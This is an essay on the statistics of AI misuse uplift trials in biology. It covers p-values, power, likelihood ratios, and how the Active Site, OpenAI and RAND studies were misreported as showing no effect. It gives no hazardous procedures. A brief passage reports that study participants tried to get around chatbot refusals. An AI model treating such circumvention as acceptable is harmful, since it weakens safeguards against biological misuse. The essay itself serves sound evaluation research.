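# Reporting the strength of evidence in trials of AI-assisted misuse: significance tests and the law of likelihood

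## Uplift trials and the significance test

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with an AI model to how well similar people do it without one. Researchers have run such trials on programmers, law students and customer service staff. The trials that matter most to safety regulators use a hazardous task, or a harmless substitute for one, and the participants are usually novices, because the worry is that an AI model could let a beginner do something that used to take an expert. AI companies and governments use the results to decide how strictly to guard a model. The result they see is usually a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", produced by a significance test. Some statisticians would rather report the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data were under one hypothesis than under another. Whether uplift trials need likelihood ratios depends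 on what a significance test can and cannot show.

### How a trial works

The term "uplift" is slightly unfortunate because it implies improvement, whereas the effect of giving people an AI model may be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running these studies and call the term a misnomer for the same reason, though it is still in common use.

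The researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign some of them to use the AI model. The rest form the control arm. Volunteers differ in talent, patience and prior knowledge, and if they chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the AI. Random assignment leaves the distribution of these differences to chance. If the researchers treat the groups alike in every other way, a gap in success rates has two possible sources, the AI model and chance. The researchers use a significance test to judge how much of the gap chance could produce.

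Participants in the control arm normally have internet access. Anyone who might misuse an AI model already has a search engine, and regulators want to know how much the model adds to that. A control arm with no technology would show a bigger gap but wouldn't measure this added effect. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the general point that a control group always has some technology, so an effect is always relative to what that group can use.

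Keeping the control arm free of AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, so some researchers try to limit the control arm to the online resources of 2023. It also warns that control participants may use a commercial AI model after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug outside the trial. If the AI does help, this cheating raises the control arm's success rate and makes the AI look less useful than it is. To prevent it, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network.

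The difficulty of the task also affects what a trial can find. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because if most people can finish it unaided, there is little room for the AI to help. This is sound advice, but if almost nobody finishes in either arm, the researchers will have too few successes to provide strong evidence under any statistical method.

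Before a trial begins, the researchers choose one outcome, the primary endpoint, as its main test. In a misuse trial this is typically whether a participant completed the whole task. Naming it early is meant to stop researchers from measuring a dozen things and then presenting the most striking one as the main result. Medicine has far more mature trial methods, yet *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols in which 62% had changed, introduced or dropped at least one primary outcome.

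Researchers usually summarize the effect on a yes-or-no endpoint as a ratio. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 40% succeed with AI and 20% without, the risk ratio is 2, while the odds ratio is (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or about 2.7. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

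If 20% of participants succeed unaided, the risk ratio cannot exceed 5, because at most 100% can succeed with AI. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, encountered this limit when they examined a threshold that Anthropic had published. A fivefold improvement on an internet baseline of 25% comes to 125%, which makes sense only if the score can go above 100%. A ratio also doesn't show how common success is, so readers need the success rates as well. A doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 has the same risk ratio as a doubling from 20% to 40%, and the *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* warns that relative measures can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare.

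### The test on an invented trial

Suppose that 20 novices attempt a task with the help of an AI model, and that 20% of such novices are known to succeed with the internet alone. (Real researchers have to estimate that 20% from their own control arm, which adds a second source of luck. Treating it as known keeps the arithmetic short.)

The test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that the AI makes no difference. Each of the 20 then has a 20% chance of success, and if they work independently the probability of exactly *k* successes is

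P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 20. The most probable count is 4, with a probability of about 0.22. Higher counts become steadily less probable: 0.055 for exactly 7, 0.022 for exactly 8, 0.007 for exactly 9.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researchers saw. For 7 successes, it is the sum of the probabilities of 7, 8, 9 and so on up to 20 successes, which is 0.087. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in the direction of "AI helps". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, regard a one-sided p-value as the right choice when the question has a direction, as it does here. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or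 lower.

| Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | One-sided p-value | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.37 | not significant |
| 6 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.20 | not significant |
| 7 | 35% | 1.75 | 2.2 | 0.087 | not significant |
| 8 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.032 | significant |

The verdict changes from "no significant uplift" at 7 successes to "significant uplift" at 8, although the two results differ by only one novice. Yet 5 and 7 successes get the same verdict, even though 5 is barely above what the internet alone would give. The verdict also depends on whether the researchers planned to count surprisingly low results as well. If they had, one common method would have them double the p-value, and 8 successes would no longer be significant, with a p-value of 0.064.

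Statistical theory does not single out 0.05. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) recall the mathematician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and researchers use it because colleges taught it to them. The Association warns against basing scientific conclusions, or business and policy decisions, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

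A p-value is also easy to mistake for the probability that the AI is useless. The 0.087 for 7 successes is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the AI is useless. Because the calculation assumes that the AI is useless, it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true. It relies on other assumptions too, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests the whole statistical model at once. If the novices swapped tips, so that their successes came in clumps, a small p-value might reflect the clumping and have nothing to do with the AI.

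### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Suppose that the count is 7, and the researchers report no significant difference. This result means only that a count of 7 or more would not be very unusual if the AI did nothing. It does not show that the AI failed to help, and the participants succeeded at nearly twice the unaided rate.

The result would also not be unusual if the AI had a large effect. Researchers can test hypotheses other than no effect, and Greenland and colleagues encourage them to do so. If the AI doubled the success rate to 40%, for example, 7 or fewer successes would occur about 42% of the time. By the test's own measure, then, the result fits a doubling well and fits no effect rather badly, yet the verdict is only that the data failed to reject the hypothesis of no effect.

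A confidence interval shows this. It is roughly the set of effect sizes that a test would not reject. For 7 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 15% to about 59% (by the standard exact method, which allows for error in both directions). The data are compatible with an AI that slightly hinders people and with one that nearly triples their success. If the statistical model is right, intervals built this way will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many trials, but that doesn't mean this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

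To support the claim that the AI makes no worrying difference, researchers would need a confidence interval whose upper end falls below the smallest effect that would worry people. Failing to detect an effect does not rule one out. Medicine has trial designs for ruling effects out, called equivalence and non-inferiority trials. Most trials, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, aim instead to show that a new treatment is superior if it is. A misuse trial designed that way is well suited to detecting a worrying effect but poorly suited to ruling one out.

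The confusion grows when people count significant and nonsignificant results across trials. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. A count would show five failures to find an effect, but combining the p-values with a standard formula gives 0.01.

### False alarms and missed effects

A significance test can give a false alarm, declaring an effect when the AI has none, or it can miss a real effect. The 0.05 threshold limits the risk of a false alarm. In the invented trial, the researchers announce an effect if they count 8 or more successes, which happens 3.2% of the time if the AI has no effect. (The figure is below 5% because the number of successes must be a whole number.) That limit applies to a single test. Researchers who test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, which is the statistical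 reason for naming one primary endpoint.

The test does not guarantee a similarly low rate of missed effects. The chance of detecting a real effect is the trial's power, which depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. If the AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 novices will reach the 8 successes needed for significance only 58% of the time, so it will miss the doubling 42% of the time. If the true rate with AI is 30%, still a 50% increase, the trial will miss it 77% of the time. With 50 novices, the threshold is 16 successes and the power to detect a doubling rises to 90%. The false-alarm rate hardly changes, because the significance convention sets it.

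Even a well-powered trial tolerates a higher risk of missing a real effect than of raising a false alarm. Hong and colleagues planned theirs for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 90% power, which means a 10% risk of missing an effect of the size they had in mind. In medicine there is a case for this, since a false alarm may put a useless drug on the market. In a misuse trial, a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, so it is far from obvious that the trial should guard more tightly against false alarms.

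Changing the significance threshold does not remove the problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early false positives set bad precedents. In the invented trial, this threshold would require 10 successes, and the trial would miss a true doubling 76% of the time. The guidelines also recommend larger samples with the stricter threshold, but volunteers who can spend weeks in a laboratory are expensive.

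Even when a trial has high power, "not significant" does not imply "no effect". The version with 50 novices has a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose that 15 of them succeed. The p-value is 0.061, so the result is not significant. But if the AI does double success, the probability of 15 or fewer successes is 0.096. Judged by these two p-values, the data are slightly more compatible with a doubling than with no effect. Power describes what a trial is likely to find before it is run, but afterward the strength of the evidence depends on the observed count.

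### What to report

Policymakers demand clear yes-or-no answers, which are hard to reconcile with messy science, according to lessons from one uplift trial published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The demand is reasonable in one respect, since a company either switches a safeguard on or leaves it off. Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical decisions are often binary, but they deny that a p-value alone can ensure that a decision is correct.

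Researchers disagree about what to report instead. The 2026 guidelines would keep the p-value but grade it with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", next to an effect size and a confidence interval. Romero-Severson and colleagues, after a pilot with ten participants, would drop formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies and record in detail where people succeed and where they get stuck. Neither proposal directly measures how strongly 7 successes out of 20 favour "the AI doubles success" over "the AI does nothing", which is close to what an official deciding about safeguards needs to know.

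## What the published trials found and how they reported it

Researchers have published only a handful of misuse trials. Participants with an AI model usually did a little better than those without one, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. Few trials were large enough to distinguish a modest benefit from chance, yet many people who repeated the results described them as evidence that AI doesn't help. The largest laboratory trial shows how this happens, and its published results are detailed enough for others to check.

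### Nine successes among 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The tasks were modelled on reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was a harmless stand-in. The primary endpoint was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

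Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

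Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result gives no sign that AI helped. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if nine successes fell at random among the 153 participants, the AI arm would get four or more of them about 76% of the time.

The result is also weak evidence that AI did not help. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI preventing three-quarters of successes and with AI more than doubling them. If two more participants with AI had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2. Active Site likewise warns in its own summary of the trial that one or two lucky participants can swing the result when so few succeed.

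The researchers had expected many more successes. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power, and the trial would have produced about 45 successes. Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) predicted lower rates, but they also expected AI to more than double success, from 12% to 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with an internet-only rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. They describe it as underpowered.

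The trial showed that hardly any novices finished, with or without AI, which "not significant" leaves out. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI has an upper limit of about 13% (by the exact method). If the true rate had been the forecasters' 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. So the data rule out the success rate that the forecasters expected with AI, but not their belief that AI would double whatever rate novices could reach unaided.

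### Signs of a modest benefit

The trial also had results for each task, including a warm-up in using pipettes and an extra task in measuring RNA.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5%) | 5 of 76 (7%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
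| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18%) | 9 of 76 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 of 77 (10%) | 5 of 76 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 59 of 76 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |

The AI arm did better on every individual task except molecular cloning. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI arm and 55.3% in the control arm. One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the p-value from 0.059 to about 0.04 and made the difference significant at the 0.05 level.

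The result did become statistically significant when the researchers looked only at the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 51 of 64 people succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it, which gives a p-value of 0.025. The estimated risk ratio barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the significant version. Excluding people after a trial has begun can undo the benefit of random assignment, because having the AI may affect who keeps coming. This is a smaller worry here, since 13 people fell below the attendance line with AI and 12 without it. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. They argue that each task measures a distinct skill, so a correction would be too strict. The most common correction for four secondary tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the p-value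 of 0.025 would not pass.

Because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they added after seeing the results. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it with the data to give a probability for each possible effect. This one assumed that the AI's effects on the five tasks were related but not identical, so the estimate for each task drew partly on the others. It also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and the prior are right, the true effect has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, and an 85.5% probability of being positive. (It is a coincidence that 2.62 is also the upper limit for the primary endpoint.)

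The same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. There were only nine successes, so the results from the other tasks outweigh them. This is reasonable if an AI that helps with cell culture is likely to help with cloning too, but the cloning result casts some doubt on that. Still, the pooled estimate uses far more of the data than the primary endpoint does, and it suggests a modest benefit without ruling out either a doubling or no effect.

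Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. (The count in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the steps are not separate tests. If more people in one arm get started, that arm will tend to stay ahead for the rest of the task. Under a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

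### What went wrong in molecular cloning

Molecular cloning was the one task on which the AI arm did worse. It involves choosing the materials and method at a computer, then doing the work by hand. Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 participants finished the task. It therefore looked as though most participants had got through the computer work with AI's help, then got stuck at the bench because they lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from practice.

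In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this was probably wrong. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people whom the original analysis had counted as correct had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 participants used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage. Of these, 12 did, so the success rate at that stage could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original coding implied.

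The 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the other participants would have failed at the bench anyway, and people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The new coding leaves the trial's comparison at 12 of 77 against 14 of 76, but it changes what we can infer from the comparison about later models. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, improving the written advice may not help them much, but a more accurate model could help a great deal if they fail because the advice is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made.

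The participants with AI seem to have noticed the bad advice. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### OpenAI's study and the Bonferroni correction

Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple tests. OpenAI did correct for them in an earlier study of GPT-4, and the correction determined that study's conclusion.

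OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and did no laboratory work. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had GPT-4.

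GPT-4 raised the experts' average score for accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average scores for completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. The study cannot separate the effect of expertise on these gains from the effect of the model version, because OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

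OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It tested five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) on each of five tasks in each of two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of the 50 p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result would need a p-value of 0.001 or lower. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not corrected for multiple tests.

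Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, criticized that footnote. He argues that the correction is meant for researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. He says OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that people answer more accurately with GPT-4, and could have tested it once. In his view, the correction hid a result that readers should have seen as significant, which is the reverse of what dishonest researchers do when they hunt for significance. He assumes OpenAI did this by accident. He also complains that OpenAI did not report the p-value it obtained.

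Marcus is right that one test of total accuracy would have come closer to what readers wanted to know. The correction is also too strict when the tests overlap, as they did here, since the same people did all five tasks and an accurate answer is likely to be a complete one. But OpenAI's report treats its five measures alike and does not name a primary endpoint. Primary endpoints exist to prevent researchers from choosing a measure because it came out significant, which is what choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would be. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance, there would have been little to argue about. Marcus calls for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, meaning one put on record beforehand.

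Some of Marcus's own statistics are weaker than the ones he criticizes. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and among the experts, more of those with GPT-4 reached that threshold on every task. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. That calculation assumes the five results are independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few more of the abler experts, it would tend to lead on all five. He also points out that on one task, four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it, so those with GPT-4 were four times as likely to do so. The p-value for that comparison is 0.17 (by Fisher's exact test, one-sided), and he picked it from ten such comparisons.

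Despite its verdict on significance, OpenAI interpreted the scores as a sign that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. It questioned whether significance was a good measure of risk, since many statistical methods guard mainly against false positives when false negatives could do far more harm. It was also unclear how large an increase in scores would be dangerous.

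OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects, but it had kept the trial small partly because every participant in such a study learns something about creating biological threats. Trials that ask people to research real threats will probably stay small for this reason, though trials on harmless substitutes avoid most of the problem.

### Very small trials and one large effect

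In the same month, RAND (2024) published a smaller study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. The study had 15 teams of three people and four scenarios, as Walsh (2024) explains in a comparison of the two studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All the teams had internet access, and in each scenario two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. Outside experts scored the plans and judged none of them likely to succeed. RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made without it.

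With 15 teams, differences in ability between the teams can easily hide the effect of a chatbot. Some of RAND's teams had trouble getting past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through the study RAND added a team with a lot of experience with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, and RAND concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to AI. If so, a test on so few teams was likely to miss a real effect. The added team's members were also good at reading the scientific literature, and one team is not enough to tell whether its score came from that or from knowing how to use the chatbot.

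The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was smaller still. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard task, getting bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers then tested the samples and confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. The AI group did better on all three measures, but the one-sided p-values are 0.26, 0.50 and 0.50. On the first attempt, with one success in the internet arm, only five out of five in the AI arm would have been significant. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the counts even harder to interpret. They fairly describe the results as consistent with uplift,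 but the results are also consistent with almost any other conclusion.

Other hands-on trials offer little more. Hong and colleagues describe such studies, including the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory work, as rare and either very small or short.

A trial can be much more decisive when the effect is large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On a test of practical virology, for example, they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for participants without AI. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the scores were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers suspect that AI added less there because they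 had already given everyone the key scientific paper. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who were using them.

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This overstates the effect, because the figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is about 3.5. That is still a very large effect, and no reasonable choice of test would make it disappear, but people with AI got most of the problems wrong.

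The result also comes from fewer people than it might seem. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice problems, switching between working with and without AI, and produced nearly 400 answers. Another 47 people did the programming problems, usually one each. The evidence that AI helped those ten people is strong, but it is less clear how large the effect would be for novices in general.

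This result differs from the Active Site trial's, but the two are compatible. Both studies used models from mid-2025, but participants in one had to give answers, while those in the other had to produce working samples, and someone who gets a better answer from AI still has to carry it out. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this only partly explains the difference, since many people with AI in the laboratory trial went wrong before they had done anything by hand.

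Anthropic's 2026 trials mostly recruited experts. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on the model's abilities and risks, reports that biologists with doctorates did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully viable. Results like these provide little evidence about novices.

### How the verdicts were retold

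Active Site described its trial carefully to the public. Its summary says that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks, that the results "suggest a positive trend", and that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The paper is less consistent. Hong and colleagues report no significant difference on the primary endpoint in their results, but in their discussion they write that AI "did not improve completion" of it, although they immediately add that low success rates limit what the trial can show. They also strengthen their wording about the upper end of the pooled estimate, which they first describe as "likely ruling out" effects above 2.62 and then, in the discussion, as "excluding" them. These changes are small, but a reader who takes one sentence from the paper may well take the stronger version.

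Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as a fact, in both their title and their introduction, that the models did not uplift novices, and ask why. Both sides of the earlier debate they describe also assumed that AI had not helped. Some people thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, and others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. But the trial had not shown that AI didn't help, and according to the pooled estimate, it probably helped a little.

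OpenAI's summary of its GPT-4 study says that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" is a claim about the largest effect that the data allow, and a nonsignificant result does not support it, especially in a study that could detect only very large effects. Bloomberg, in a passage that Marcus quotes, then reported that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats, although OpenAI's statement was about scores on written answers. Even Walsh, who warns against treating either study as conclusive, writes that both concluded that chatbots gave users no edge. OpenAI had said that GPT-4 may have given experts an edge.

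Of the trials' results, RAND's was restated in the most different ways. RAND's key finding was "no statistically significant difference" in the viability of the plans. A post on the forum LessWrong quotes this finding accurately, but its title is *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* (2024). OpenAI wrote that RAND's researchers had concluded that AI models do not increase access to information, and Marcus referred to a study "claiming no effect".

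RAND had encouraged some of this. In the report's abstract, RAND says that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which allows that the study may have missed a change. The news site DailyAI quotes a RAND headline, "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", which asserts that any effect is too small to matter. A study of 15 teams cannot establish that. Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk", and he suggests that this may be an overstatement because the study looked only at planning. RAND also reported the result in its policy newsletter, where *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) reported that existing models could produce troubling content but that this often mirrored what was readily available online.

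RAND's abstract explicitly limited the finding to "the existing generation" of models, a qualification that is also easily lost. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), an essay RAND published in December 2025, argues that newer models do raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. The two publications are compatible because they concern models almost two years apart, but someone who remembered only that RAND had found AI does not increase the risk would think one of them must be wrong.

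## The law of likelihood

Readers who turned "no significant difference" into "no effect" wanted to know which of two claims the data favoured: that AI helps, or that it doesn't. A significance test cannot tell them, because it compares the data with only one of the claims. The law of likelihood is a rule for comparing two. Its first part concerns direction: data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they were more probable under A than under B. Its second part concerns strength, which the law equates with the likelihood ratio:

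P(data, if A is true) ÷ P(data, if B is true).

A ratio of 1 is neutral. A ratio of 4 favours A, and a ratio of 1/4 favours B equally strongly.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" means much the same as "probability", but the statistician Ronald Fisher gave it a separate meaning in 1921. Nerlove (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle*, quotes him calling the two "quantities of an entirely different nature". Under any one hypothesis, such as that an AI model has no effect on 20 novices, the probabilities of the 21 possible counts of successes add up to 1. The likelihoods of different hypotheses for a single observed count don't have to add up to any fixed total, because each is calculated under a different hypothesis, so a likelihood of 0.17 doesn't mean that a hypothesis has a 17% chance of being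 true.

### The invented trial again

In the invented trial of 20 novices, let A be the hypothesis that AI doubles the success rate from the known 20% to 40%, and B the hypothesis that it has no effect. The number of ways to pick *k* people out of 20 appears in both probabilities and cancels, which leaves

likelihood ratio = (0.4/0.2)^*k* × (0.6/0.8)^(20 − *k*) = 2^*k* × 0.75^(20 − *k*).

Each novice who succeeds doubles the ratio, and each novice who fails reduces it by a quarter.

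| Successes out of 20 | Probability if no effect | Probability if AI doubles success | Likelihood ratio, doubling over no effect | One-sided p-value | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.43 | 0.37 | not significant |
| 6 | 0.109 | 0.124 | 1.1 | 0.20 | not significant |
| 7 | 0.055 | 0.166 | 3.0 | 0.087 | not significant |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.180 | 8.1 | 0.032 | significant |

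The first three results are all statistically non-significant, but they don't all favour the same hypothesis. Seven successes are three times as probable if AI doubles the success rate as if it has no effect, so they favour a doubling. Five successes favour no effect, by 2.3 to 1. Six are almost neutral. None of this is strong evidence, but a company that reported seven successes as "no significant uplift" would give the impression that the data favoured no effect, when of these two hypotheses they favour a doubling.

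Results with the same p-value can also differ in strength. If 16 out of 50 novices succeed, the p-value is 0.031, almost the same as for 8 out of 20, but the likelihood ratio is only 3.7, compared with 8.1 for the smaller trial. The 40% success rate in the smaller trial is exactly the rate expected under a doubling, while the 32% in the larger trial lies between the rates expected under the two hypotheses. A larger trial can reach significance with a smaller increase, and so with a result that fits a doubling less well.

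The ratio always compares two named hypotheses. Seven successes favour a doubling over no effect, but they also slightly favour a success rate of 35% over one of 40%. Both hypotheses must be simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible count. "AI raises the success rate to 40%" is simple, but "AI helps" is not, because it covers every rate from just above 20% to 100%, and each gives 7 successes a different probability. Fisher, quoted by the statistician George Barnard (1972), compared "the likelihood of A or B" to "the income of Peter or Paul", which nobody can know without knowing which man is meant. Some statisticians handle such composite hypotheses by averaging over the possible rates, which gives a Bayes factor, but they must then decide how much weight to give each rate.

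### From two archers to Royall

The reasoning is much older than the name. In 1777 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used it on a problem that the philosopher Ian Hacking (1972) retells with two archers, a master and an untalented novice. One of them has been shooting at a target, and the arrows cluster around the bullseye. If the novice shot them, something very improbable happened, so we favour the master. We still can't say how probable it is that the master was shooting, because we don't know how the two decided who would shoot. Leonhard Euler objected at the time that Bernoulli's advice was metaphysical, not mathematical. Hacking agrees, but he thinks the same is true of every other starting point for statistical inference.

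Hacking had named the law seven years earlier, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). His chapter *The law of likelihood* begins with a scholar editing a thirteenth-century fragment of Cicero. The scholar finds a mistake that classical authors seldom made but medieval copyists often did, and guesses that the fragment is unreliable. He knows that such mistakes are more common in unreliable fragments than in reliable ones, but not what share of the fragments containing them are unreliable. Hacking wanted a rule to justify this guess, and proposed that, of two propositions consistent with what we already know, "the better supported is that with the greater likelihood" (quoted in *St. Augustine's question*, 2022). The contents list of his book describes any such law as a conjecture to be tested by its consequences.

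This wording covers which hypothesis the evidence favors, but not how strongly. Barnard's review of the book restates the law for trials with a countable set of outcomes, and his version also only ranks the hypotheses. Later writers have credited Hacking with more. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* attributes both parts of the law to him and treats the later version as a rewording of the second.

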